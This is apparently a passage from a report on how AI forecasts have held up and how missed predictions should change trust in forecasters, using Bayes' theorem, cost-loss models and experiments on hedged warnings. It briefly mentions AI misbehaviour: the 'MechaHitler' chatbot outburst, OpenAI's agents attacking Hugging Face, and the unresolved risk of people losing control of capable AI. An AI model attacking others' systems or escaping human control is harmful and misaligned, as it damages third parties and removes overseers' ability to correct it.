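| SWE-bench Verified | Survey: 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI revenue, annualized | Survey: $16 billion by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |

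The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although nobody has formally validated the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

People inside AI safety have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. An older model by Cotra assumed that algorithms improved by 30% a year when the true figure was nearer 200%, according to a review by Alexander quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. She had relied mainly on a study of an easy image-recognition task, where most of the improvements had already been made. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's January forecast of how long a software task AI would manage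 that year already looked too conservative by early March.

Company leaders were the main group to expect progress too soon. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they promised in six months took between six and 18 months. That is a decent record, but a chief executive who has named a date may still miss it.

These results are limited evidence about when AGI will arrive. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines before 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest. The others were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Someone can predict next year's scores well and still be wrong about AGI by decades, because the disagreement is largely over how much benchmark scores indicate about progress toward AGI.

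### Who writes the code

The recent miss that critics cite most is Amodei's March 2025 forecast that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" within six months, though he did not specify whose code. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed, as does Redwood Research. However, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, as saying in January 2026 that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code.

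Amodei's prediction was wrong if he meant the world's programmers, as almost everyone who heard it assumed. If he meant Anthropic, it had come true by January 2026, by the company's own account. That was ten months after he spoke, within Todd's range of six to 18 months. The share of code AI writes is also a weak measure of who is doing the work, since a programmer who checks and directs everything may type none of it. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei made a more demanding prediction, that the industry was six to 12 months from AI handling most software engineering from start to finish. That gives him until January 2027.

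AI Forecast Ledger had settled only five forecasts by August 2026. The one it found correct was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Besides Amodei's, the failures were Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Hinton's about radiologists. The low score may partly reflect the site's choice of the most publicized predictions, which tend to be extreme. The annual State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) offers a less selective sample. It grades 69 of the report's own one-year forecasts and lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

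The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists failed predictions going back to the 1950s and some that are still open. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1970, Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. The list leaves out predictions that came true, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate. It does show that eminent people have repeatedly expected human-level AI decades too soon, which is a fair reason to discount the next predicted date somewhat.

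Some of the Archive's entries are weaker than they look. It lists Andrew Ng's claim that AI could automate one-second mental tasks "either now or in the near future" with a deadline of 2021, which does not appear in the quotation. Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The Archive responds that the number of American radiologists has grown. This shows that his advice about training was wrong, but not how well the software reads scans.

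### Test scores and ordinary work

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, a November 2026 essay by Naam, poses a more serious challenge to the favourable grades. Naam estimates the longest tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a person. He gets about nine minutes from internal Google data and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's own figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The original *AI 2027* curve is more than 100 times too high.

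Some of this gap is unsurprising, because METR times its tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster, as both METR and the *AI 2027* team recognised. But even if experts are ten times faster, the benchmark extrapolations are still three or four times too long.

A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would delay the forecasts without refuting them. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if task length doubles every four months, real work would reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months. Naam's claim that the gap is widening matters more. He bases it on OpenAI's real-world figure, which grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If he is right, the predictions for late 2027 are unlikely to come true. The evidence so far covers a few months at one company, and staff may give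 AI harder jobs as it improves, which would hold down the success rate. He also had to leave out Anthropic, where METR reported the acceleration, because the company has not published comparable data.

AI has improved on tests about as fast as the bolder forecasters expected, and faster than most others expected. The bolder forecasters have a much weaker case on the messy work that the tests are supposed to represent.

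### Effects on the economy

Among economic measures, the optimists have done best on revenue. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion by September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion. The blog Planned Obsolescence reports that its forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too bullish about benchmarks and much too bearish about revenue.

However, revenue measures what customers pay, and they may pay for tools that have not yet made them more productive. Todd finds no large effect on GDP or employment so far. He does not count this as a failed forecast, because he and most forecasters had expected no such effect by now. In early 2025 he wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while. The lack of growth that Hanania complains about therefore counts against people who promised early upheaval, many of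 whom run AI companies.

Wolfe (2026), in *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True*, reports Altman's admission that the industry had been roughly right about the technology but "pretty wrong on the social and economic implications". Amodei, who had warned that half of entry-level jobs could disappear, was by then talking about how firms could do the same work with fewer resources. The economist David Autor suggests that such executives may have noticed the labour market changing more slowly than they expected, or realised that telling people your product will destroy the economy is bad for business. Jack Dorsey cited AI when he halved the workforce at his payments company, Block, but Wolfe points out that executives like to blame AI for cuts they might have made anyway, so layoffs will not settle whether the forecasts were right.

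As of December 2026, then, predictions of rapid economic upheaval have not come true, though many of them still have time to run.

### Whether the warnings of harm were false

Early in 2025, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people in AI safety write, looked for failed predictions of catastrophe. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose had said that people were starting to discount the warnings because new systems kept coming out and the world had not ended. The contributor began with five public accusations of this kind, including Roose's, and found that none cited a failed prediction. The best-known public warnings of 2023 were the open letter asking for a six-month pause, the short statement on extinction risk signed by leading researchers, and Yudkowsky's article in TIME, and none of them gave a date.

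The contributor then asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of AI catastrophe that events had since disproved. Nobody produced one that met this standard. The contributor admitted that the search was weak, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and they were disproportionately sympathetic. It also missed some old material. The audit describes Yudkowsky as repeatedly refusing to give dates, but the Archive quotes him in 2001 guessing that self-improving AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. He was forecasting when the technology would arrive and did not mention disaster, but critics can reasonably bring it up.

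The replies did include some proposed regulations. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, had suggested that AI models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 computing operations could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned, and that their developers should face strict controls. Meta had already released a model above the lower limit, Llama 2, for anyone to download. StopAI, a protest group, had allegedly demanded the deletion of every model above that limit, though the contributor could not confirm this.

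A proposal like this is a precaution, like inspecting boilers because a few might burst. It does not predict that any particular model will cause a disaster, so a harmless model does not prove it wrong. But a listener who hears that models of a certain size need emergency controls will probably conclude that experts think such models are dangerous, and the experts look foolish when millions of people then use them without incident. The contributor therefore judged the low threshold a mistake that strengthened the accusation of crying wolf, even though no prediction had failed.

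GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, is probably the most common example of an alleged false alarm. OpenAI at first released only a smaller version and did not publish the full model until that November. People now remember this as the time OpenAI called a primitive chatbot too dangerous to release, and some cite it as a failed prophecy of doom. OpenAI's stated concern was misuse, such as the mass production of misleading text, and it held the model back to study that risk. No flood of such text followed the release, so GPT-2 is arguably a false alarm about misinformation, but it is not evidence that anyone was wrong about extinction.

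Forecasts of misinformation have a poor record more generally. In 2021 Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a prediction of the next five years of AI that Astral Codex Ten describes as astonishingly accurate. Its errors included predicting a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen, and placing American limits on chip exports to China and AI's first victory over people at the game Diplomacy years too late.

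Other dangers arrived sooner than expected. During 2025, OpenAI raised its rating of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear risk from medium to high, which Epoch AI's forecasters had given only a 30% chance. *AI 2027* predicted that 2025 would bring no more unprompted chatbot outbursts as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Lifland and Kokotajlo concede that the "MechaHitler" episode, which users had partly provoked, may count against this prediction.

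These cases involve dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and some real damage has followed, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. None of them tests the central warning, that people could lose control of much more capable AI, and that warning has neither come true nor failed. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can grade a claim that a model is safely aligned until something goes badly wrong. The forum contributor wrote that if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years at most, it will be fair to say that the AI safety community cried wolf.

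## What a missed date should do to trust, in theory

If a forecaster says that AGI will probably arrive by the end of 2027 and it doesn't, a listener should trust that forecaster less. The listener can work out how much less using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs given new evidence, provided they can say what they believed beforehand.

A hypothetical listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable or an alarmist. If the forecaster is reliable, events happen as often as stated, so four in five of those given an 80% chance come true. If the forecaster is an alarmist, the event has a 5% chance of happening, whatever probability the forecaster states. The forecaster gives AGI by the end of 2027 an 80% chance, and the year ends without it.

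Before the date passed, the chance that the forecaster was reliable and would miss was 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. The chance that the forecaster was an alarmist and would miss was 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. The total chance of a miss was therefore 0.575. After one miss, the listener's trust falls from 50% to 0.10 ÷ 0.575, or about 17%.

If the forecaster had said 25%, the first figure would have been 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and the total 0.85, leaving trust at 0.375 ÷ 0.85, or about 44%. That forecast already implied that AGI would probably not come by 2027, so its absence does little to distinguish the two types.

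If the forecaster says 25%, but a headline reports this as "AGI is coming by 2027" and the listener takes it as 95%, the first figure becomes 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 and the total 0.50, so trust falls to 5%. The forecaster has lost nine-tenths of the listener's trust, when a missed 25% forecast should have reduced it by about an eighth.

| Probability the listener heard | Reliable and missed | Alarmist and missed | Trust after a miss | Trust if the event happens |
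|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.025 | 0.475 | 5% | 95% |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.475 | 17% | 94% |
| 25% | 0.375 | 0.475 | 44% | 83% |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.475 | 49% | 67% |

Sounding more certain earns a forecaster little extra trust. Trust after a success is 12 points higher in the 95% row than in the 25% row, but trust after a miss is 39 points lower. When the two outcomes are weighted by the listener's own probabilities, average trust is 50% in every row. The average must stay the same because a listener who expects to trust the forecaster less next year should already trust them less.

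The result also depends on how much the listener trusted the forecaster beforehand. After the missed 80% forecast, an admirer who began at 90% is still at 65%, while a sceptic who began at 10% drops to about 2%. The example also assumes that a forecaster who isn't reliable is worthless. If the alternative is instead a competent but overconfident forecaster, whose 80% events happen half the time, trust in full reliability falls to 29%, but either type is still worth listening to.

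### When a false alarm is worth having

People can also have good reason to act on a warning they expect to be false. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) treats the fable as what meteorologists call a cost-loss problem. Running to help the boy costs the villagers C, and a wolf that nobody drives off costs them L. If the probability of a wolf is p, staying at home has an expected cost of p × L, so running is cheaper whenever p is greater than C ÷ L. If running costs six villagers an hour's work at $10 each ($60), and staying at home when there is a wolf costs them three sheep at $200 each ($600), they should run at any probability above 10%. If all the warnings were close to that threshold, about nine in ten would be false, but the villagers in the fable gave up after two or three false alarms.

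Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, makes the same argument about AI. If a wolf attack would be a hundred times worse than a wasted trip, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to stop one attack. She complains that people treat a single unfulfilled alarm as a disgrace. When they ask her whether AI safety researchers cried wolf over some early GPT model, she is tempted to answer that she knows of nobody who did, but she thinks saying so would concede that one mistaken warning is shameful.

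Her figure assumes that the precaution works. L is the loss that acting would avoid, so if the villagers drive off only half the wolves, the threshold doubles to 2% and the number of tolerable false alarms falls to 49. It also assumes that a false alarm is about as burdensome as an hour's run, which may be true of a safety test but not of a year without new models. If the loss is human extinction, the ratio becomes so small that the rule would justify almost any precaution on almost any warning. Most opponents of precaution will therefore dispute the probability, so the listener must again ask whether the forecaster is reliable.

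One reader replied to Grace that the shepherd has more to lose from a wolf than his neighbours, who own fewer of the sheep. Suppose a wolf would harm him a hundred times as much as raising an alarm does, but would harm them only ten times as much as answering it does. He should then shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%, and they should come only when it is above 10%. If he usually shouts at 2% or 3%, the neighbours lose by answering. Because all his shouts sound alike, they will also stay at home when he is nearly sure, even though neither side has made a mistake.

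This reply is strong when applied to AI. A researcher who fears extinction loses little if a government delays the next generation of models, but a minister has to answer for the lost growth and a company loses sales. The minister and the company's executives could also die in the catastrophe, so they should care about it as much as the researcher does. But a minister with four years in office may reasonably give more weight to the cost of acting than to a disaster that might come later.

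Roulston and Smith calculate when a forecaster should issue warnings if false alarms make people less likely to comply. In their simplest case, the forecaster warns whenever the probability exceeds a threshold w, and the share of people who comply is also w. Compliance therefore ranges from zero for a forecaster who warns every day to 100% for one who warns only when certain. If all probabilities are equally common and the precaution costs almost nothing, the loss avoided is proportional to w × (1 − w²), which is greatest when w is 1 ÷ √3, or about 58%. The forecaster should therefore stay silent below 58%, even though listeners should act on nearly any probability. Roulston and Smith note that the UK's Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather.

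That advice works badly for AI. Hinton has put the risk of extinction at 10–20%, and Christiano the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 15%. If forecasters stayed silent below 58%, the public would hear from neither of them, only from people who think disaster more likely than not. In Roulston and Smith's wider model, raising the threshold also helps little when confident forecasts are rare and listeners are very intolerant of false alarms. It lowers the expected cost by less than 5%, because such listeners have hardly any near-certain forecasts to act on. Roulston and Smith recommend publishing the probability and letting each user compare it with their own costs, which would let the neighbours ignore a 2% warning and still respond to a 40% one.

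A forecaster can also try to raise fewer false alarms. The model in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019) suggests that the best remedy is to detect threats better, and that making evacuation orders more credible without making them more accurate is wasteful. For AI, that would mean better measuring what models can do inside the companies, where outsiders currently see very little.

### Five warnings of 10%

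A forecast that states a low probability is hard to check after only a few misses. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* describes villagers who respond to the boy's first warning, find no wolf and call him an alarmist. Some ignore his second warning, and all ignore his third, when the wolf comes and eats them. The first two quiet days were no reason to doubt him, since two 5% warnings in a row will pass without a wolf about 90% of the time. But a boy who had made up the 5% when the real chance was one in a thousand would also have had two quiet days, so the villagers could not tell whether the boy's estimate was sound.

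Suppose an expert says every January that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe that year, and five years pass without one. If 10% was right each time and the years were independent, the chance of five quiet years was 0.9^5, or 59%. If the real figure was 1%, the chance was 0.99^5, or 95%. A listener who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should now lower the probability that the expert is right from 50% to 0.59 ÷ (0.59 + 0.95), or about 38%. That is a real loss of trust, but a small one, even though newspapers would call this five failed predictions. It would take about 23 quiet years in total to bring the listener down to 10%.

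The five warnings may also depend on one assumption, such as that a certain training method will produce disobedient models. In that case they are all right or all wrong, and five quiet years give the listener less evidence than five separate tests would. A commenter on *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* pointed out another ambiguity. The boy may mean that a wolf could come on any evening, in which case villagers who panic today have misunderstood him. Or he may shout each time he hears a rustle that raises the probability to 5%, in which case they will learn to ignore him as people ignore car alarms.

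Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, argues that someone who gives a vague new danger a 10% chance of being real should think it about 90% likely that much greater clarity would make them less worried. Most reasonable worries of this kind will therefore fade once people understand them, and the ones that last will tend to be those that nobody can analyse well. If the public counts every worry that fades as an expert mistake, it will end up distrusting experts who were right to raise those worries.

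Grace's answer is to keep long records of what people and movements have predicted, and to score them. The usual measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 95% scores 0.90, 80% scores 0.64, 25% scores 0.06 and 10% scores 0.01. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

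The Brier score rewards honest forecasts. If an event's real probability is q and the forecaster says r, the expected score is (r − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The forecaster can change only the first term, which is smallest when r equals q, so overstating or understating the probability worsens the expected score.

However, five forecasts are too few for a Brier score to be very useful. Suppose an expert always says 10%, a rival always says 1%, and 10% is correct. The expert gets the better score only if more than 5.5% of the events happen. With five forecasts, that requires at least one event, so the expert has a 59% chance of losing despite being right. The expert's chance of winning is about 61% with 20 forecasts and about 94% with 100.

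A useful forecasting record would have to consist mostly of smaller questions, such as next year's test scores, company revenues or security incidents, because nobody can wait to see how a hundred possible catastrophes turn out. A forecaster who is repeatedly overconfident about these questions deserves less trust about the next decade, but a good record on them doesn't establish much about whether AI will escape control.

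### Forecasters who protect their reputations

So far the forecaster has reported a belief without worrying about what the audience will think. Economists have found that concern for reputation can make honest forecasters less informative.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who does not know the speaker's motives and can learn about them only from the speaker's conduct. Speakers build credibility by being accurate and useful over a long period, and at some point they may benefit from exploiting it. But a self-interested speaker has the same reason as an honest one to be accurate on small matters. An AI company's record on benchmarks should therefore do little to reassure anyone who suspects that its largest claims are advertising.

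Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, shows that such suspicion can reduce trust in an adviser even when the warning was correct. Suppose a policymaker thinks danger and safety equally likely, and an adviser has private evidence that is right 80% of the time. The adviser is equally likely to be honest or to want strict policy and raise the alarm regardless of the evidence, so only an all-clear would prove the adviser honest. If the adviser raises the alarm and the danger turns out to be real, the chance that the adviser is honest falls from 50% to 44% (0.4 ÷ 0.9), because an honest adviser had an 80% chance of raising it and a biased one 100%. If there was no danger, the chance falls to 17%.

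In the earlier AGI example, a correct forecast raised trust because the listener doubted only the forecaster's skill. In Morris's model, the listener doubts the adviser's motive, so sounding the alarm always hurts the adviser's reputation. An honest adviser who wants to be heard on later questions therefore has a reason to play down the danger now. If the adviser cares enough about those later questions, nobody can learn anything from the advice. People have both doubts about AI forecasters. Critics who question their motives accuse laboratory leaders of selling a product and campaigners of wanting regulation whatever the evidence.

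Doubt about a forecaster's skill can also be enough on its own to distort a forecast. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models a forecaster who has some private evidence and wants to look well informed. The audience later sees the outcome and judges how good that evidence was.

Suppose everybody expects AGI around 2040, but one forecaster has private evidence pointing to 2028 that deserves the same weight as the common view. The honest forecast is 2034, halfway between the two. But an audience that takes the forecast as honest can work backwards to 2028, and the forecaster, who expects 2034, knows that 2028 will probably look like poor information. The forecaster would rather the audience believe that the private evidence had pointed to 2034, and so announces 2037, the midpoint of 2034 and 2040. In the model, if the honest weight on private evidence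 is k, the shaded forecast uses k², so a weight of one half becomes one quarter.

In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) explain that forecasters are tempted to shade their predictions because they fear listeners will attribute an extreme one to noise. A sophisticated audience would expect the shading and correct for it, so in equilibrium forecasts become vaguer instead of biased. In an earlier version of the theory, *Professional Advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999) find that experts can then credibly convey the direction of their evidence but not its strength. An audience would learn that someone thinks AGI is nearer than most people suppose, but little about how much nearer.

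Competition instead pushes forecasts away from the consensus. If only the most accurate forecaster in a large field wins attention, a forecast near the consensus earns little even when it is right, because many others share the credit. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest model, the forecaster with evidence for 2028 gives it a weight of about 0.62 instead of 0.5, and names the middle of 2032. The same beliefs have now produced three dates, 2037, 2034 and 2032, depending only on how the audience gives credit. Forecasters who know they are unusually good have a further reason to exaggerate, since better experts hold more extreme views on average.

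It is hard to say which pressure is stronger in AI. Among financial forecasters, the errors that Ottaviani and Sørensen review fit the contest theory better. An academic with a settled reputation would lose more from an eccentric forecast than a newcomer trying to build one, and the public is more likely to remember who was right first than how far off everyone was. But Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, found in ten studies with 5,342 participants that people hold back warnings about unlikely but large risks because they expect to be blamed if nothing happens. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the reputation theory in a laboratory and confirmed parts of it, including that people report more truthfully when the outcome is more uncertain.

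Ottaviani and Sørensen also show how to restore honesty. If the audience commits beforehand to judging forecasters only by the size of their errors, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. A Brier score agreed in advance creates the same incentive for probability forecasts. This works only while the people whose opinion matters keep to the agreement, and a legislator who has read one mocking headline in January 2028 will not look up forecasters' scores.

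### Colleagues who named no date

In *Reputational cheap talk*, experts whose evidence is independent are judged separately, so one expert's error does not affect another's standing. Spillover, in which people who did not make the failed prediction also lose credibility, is therefore rational only to the extent that the listener thinks the experts share something that made one of them wrong.

Suppose the listener whose trust in a forecaster fell from 50% to 17% also started with 50% trust in the forecaster's colleague. The listener thinks there is a chance c that the two rely on the same methods and information, so that they are either both reliable or both alarmists. Otherwise, whether one is reliable is no evidence about the other. Trust in the colleague should then become c × 17% + (1 − c) × 50%, which is 50% if c is zero, about 34% if c is a half, and 17% if c is one.

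So the colleague's best defence is to have shown beforehand that c is small. People who relied on the same METR report for their 2027 dates have a high c and should expect to lose trust together. David Krueger, whose case for caution does not depend on short timelines, should have a low c, but only among listeners who know that. A lower probability stated publicly at the time is much more convincing than a colleague's claim after the miss that they never believed the date.

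Shared evidence can also reduce the blame for those who made the prediction. If good forecasters tend to see the same information, a mistake they all made suggests bad luck more than incompetence, and a lone mistake looks worse. This gives each forecaster a reason to stay close to the others' predictions, which protects the individual but makes it harder for outsiders to judge them individually.

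The problem is worse for large groups. If twenty people each make one well-calibrated 80% forecast on unrelated matters, the chance that at least one misses is 1 − 0.8^20, or almost 99%. A listener who judges the group by its worst miss will condemn it even if its forecasters are good. AI safety is especially vulnerable to this because its members' estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from negligible to nearly certain, and opponents can choose whom to quote.

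### Warnings that prevent what they predict

All of these calculations assume that the forecast does not affect the event. Ottaviani and Sørensen state this assumption explicitly, and it is reasonable for forecasts of national income. But people who warn about AI are trying to change what happens, and if they succeed, what they warned of may never happen.

Suppose the 80% forecast was of a disaster, and it led governments to take precautions that removed three-quarters of the risk. The chance of disaster is now 20% if the forecaster is reliable and 1.25% if the forecaster is an alarmist. The chances of a quiet outcome are 80% and 98.75%, so trust after a quiet outcome should be 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.9875), or about 45%. Without the precautions it would have been 17%. If the precautions had removed the risk entirely, a quiet outcome would have been certain with either forecaster, and trust should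 have stayed at 50%. A listener who overlooks the precautions will lose too much trust in a forecaster whose warning helped reduce the risk.

Any forecaster whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can claim that precautions averted it. The claim deserves belief only if someone took those precautions and separate evidence shows that they work. Preferably, the forecaster also said beforehand which precautions would be enough. Comparisons with places that did nothing would help, although people still argue over Y2K, the computer bug expected on 1 January 2000, despite having such comparisons. For AI, there may be no such places, because a few companies supply most of the world.

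Predictions of when AGI will arrive are somewhat easier to judge than predictions of disaster, because outsiders can at least see a treaty or an announced halt in training, though nobody can observe when AGI would otherwise have come. If a six-month pause begins in autumn 2027 and AGI has still not arrived in 2030, the pause explains very little of the delay, and the forecaster should lose nearly as much trust as if there had been no pause.

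Warnings might also bring AGI nearer. If Marcus is right that talk of imminent AGI makes governments eager for the technology, some forecasts may come true partly because people believed them. A listener who gave those forecasters full credit for accuracy would be trusting them too much.

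## Experiments on confident and hedged warnings

Psychologists and economists have run experiments on how people react to failed forecasts, since few people work through Bayes' theorem when a forecast fails. Most of these experiments concern frost, volcanoes or car accidents, not AI. They show fairly consistently that confident speakers gain trust at first and lose more of it after a mistake. Whether hedging (stating one's uncertainty) prevents that loss depends on how the speaker hedges and what happens next.

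### Repeated false alarms

In the cry-wolf effect, people respond less to a warning because earlier ones were false. In work published in 1984, the psychologist Breznitz studied this effect by threatening volunteers with an electric shock. Three successive warnings came before the shock, and the volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz used this pattern to try to separate how false alarms affect people's fear of the next warning from how they affect whether people act on it. The distinction matters for AI because someone may stop fearing AI but still support safety tests, or fear it and do nothing.

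LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, measured trust and action separately. They had 354 students play the manager of a road-maintenance company over 60 simulated nights. Each night the students saw a temperature forecast, and most groups also received a computer's advice on whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting made sense whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. LeClerc and Joslyn varied the probability at which the computer advised salting, which changed the number of false alarms. In the table, a compliance score of 1.00 means students acted as they would have without advice.

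| Computer advised salt at | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Frosts missed (of 18) | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of frost | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, but only by 0.43 points on a six-point scale. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that LeClerc and Joslyn knew of no earlier controlled experiment that had found a significant cry-wolf effect in weather decisions, and that they called the effect in their own experiment moderate. Students gave their highest trust rating to the computer that advised salting least often, but they largely ignored its advice, perhaps because it had missed 11 of the 18 frosts.

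Roulston and Smith had argued that forecasters could keep people's trust by warning less often. In this experiment, raising the threshold for warning from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Telling students the probability of frost along with the advice worked better. At the 20% threshold, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and trust from 2.42 to 2.83, though the difference in trust could be due to chance.

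Another version of the salting game, with 284 students, tested what happens when forecasts are badly wrong. When the game began with fairly accurate forecasts, students who saw probabilities made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more than students who saw only a temperature. When it began with a run of large errors, the advantage of probabilities disappeared. Students who began with the large errors rated the better forecasts that followed at 2.36 out of 5, compared with 2.86 from students who began with the better forecasts. This is a problem for AI forecasters, because a missed 2027 date would be the first of their forecasts that many people notice.

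Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared firm advice with probabilities more directly. Each of 240 students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. The students knew that the chance of a loss would average 50%, so without further information it made sense to take the risk if avoiding it cost 75 tokens and to pay if it cost 25. Before each round, some students received firm advice, some the probability of a loss, some both and some neither.

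Firm advice worked slightly better than probabilities when it agreed with the default. Probabilities worked much better when the forecast was a reason to abandon the default, as an alarm is. In that case, students who saw a probability made the right choice 88% of the time at the high cost and 94% at the low cost, compared with 62% and 68% for students who saw only advice.

False alarms seem to explain part of this gap. In Bolton and Katok's statistical model, each past wrong forecast lowered the odds of a student heeding the next alarm by about 5% if the student saw probabilities, and by about 9% if the student saw only advice. Ten such errors would lower the odds by about 42% and 61%, respectively. These figures compare students in the same round of the game, because students also learned to make better choices as they played.

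In a second study, Bolton and Katok told some students exactly how they had calculated the advice. They found little evidence that this explanation could replace stating the probability. This suggests that if a campaigner says "act now" and mentions the uncertainty only on a methods page, that page won't help much after a false alarm.

Students in both games saw dozens of outcomes in a single session, but nobody will see that many AGI deadlines pass. The games are therefore better evidence about repeated warnings, such as annual risk estimates or alerts about dangerous models, than about a single well-known prediction of when AGI will arrive.

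### Confidence before the outcome

People who don't yet know whether a speaker is right tend to trust confidence. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, asked participants to judge two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first, participants found the confident witness more credible than the hesitant one. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney later explained that people without other information assume a confident speaker is more likely to be correct.

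*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic. The experiments varied what people read about the uncertainty of scientific projections and who was criticising the science. Emphasising uncertainty reduced trust in some contexts, while playing it down could increase support for science-based policy in the short term, which gives campaigners who need support quickly some reason to sound certain.

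However, the immediate loss of trust from hedging depends on the kind of hedge. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Numerical ranges reduced trust only slightly, and vaguer verbal statements of uncertainty caused most of the loss. The figures described present conditions, such as unemployment, so people might react differently to uncertainty about events ten years away.

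*Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe et al., 2019) tested how a national sample of Americans responded to forecasts of sea-level rise. Giving a best and a worst case along with the main estimate increased trust in the scientists. That gain disappeared when the text added that storm surges made the full effects impossible to predict.

For AI, this suggests that saying "probably between 2027 and 2040" would harm a speaker's reputation less than saying "nobody knows". Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted campaigners to say that nobody knew when AGI would arrive. That may be the most accurate statement, but it resembles the statement that removed the benefit in Howe's experiment. A campaigner could instead give a wide range and explain why it is so wide.

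Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, found that calling an event "unlikely" or giving it a 20% likelihood made no reliable difference to an expert's credibility before participants knew the outcome. In some of the earlier studies they review, people thought a forecaster who gave a range was more honest, but had more doubts about the forecaster's competence.

The usual questions about trust and expertise may also fail to detect a drawback of hedging that is specific to warnings of extinction. Wennerberg, an outsider who assumes that AI safety researchers are sincere, asks why they have so much trouble convincing others that they are. He thinks most people who believed in even a 10% chance of extinction next year would be frantic, so careful qualifications and neat charts make the researchers seem insincere. Nobody would doubt that the protesters who chained themselves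 to OpenAI's gates believed the warnings. A listener could rate a calm forecaster as expert and unbiased and still conclude that the danger can't be very serious. That would weaken the case for hedging, though Wennerberg is giving his impression and has not measured the effect.

### After the forecast fails

According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the 103 participants in this study found the confident witness more credible until the experimenters revealed that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier on the day of the accident. The participants then found the hesitant witness more credible, although the error did not concern the accident. A forecaster who is confidently wrong about a date for AGI might likewise lose credibility on whether AI is dangerous.

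MacCoun and colleagues ran two further experiments to test what people relied on when they changed their minds. Which of two witnesses people believed depended on calibration, the match between how sure the witnesses were and how often they were right, rather than on confidence or accuracy alone. People forgave an error more readily if the witness had not been sure. This resembles the calculation in which a listener lost most of their trust in a forecaster after a missed 80% forecast but little after a missed 25% forecast.

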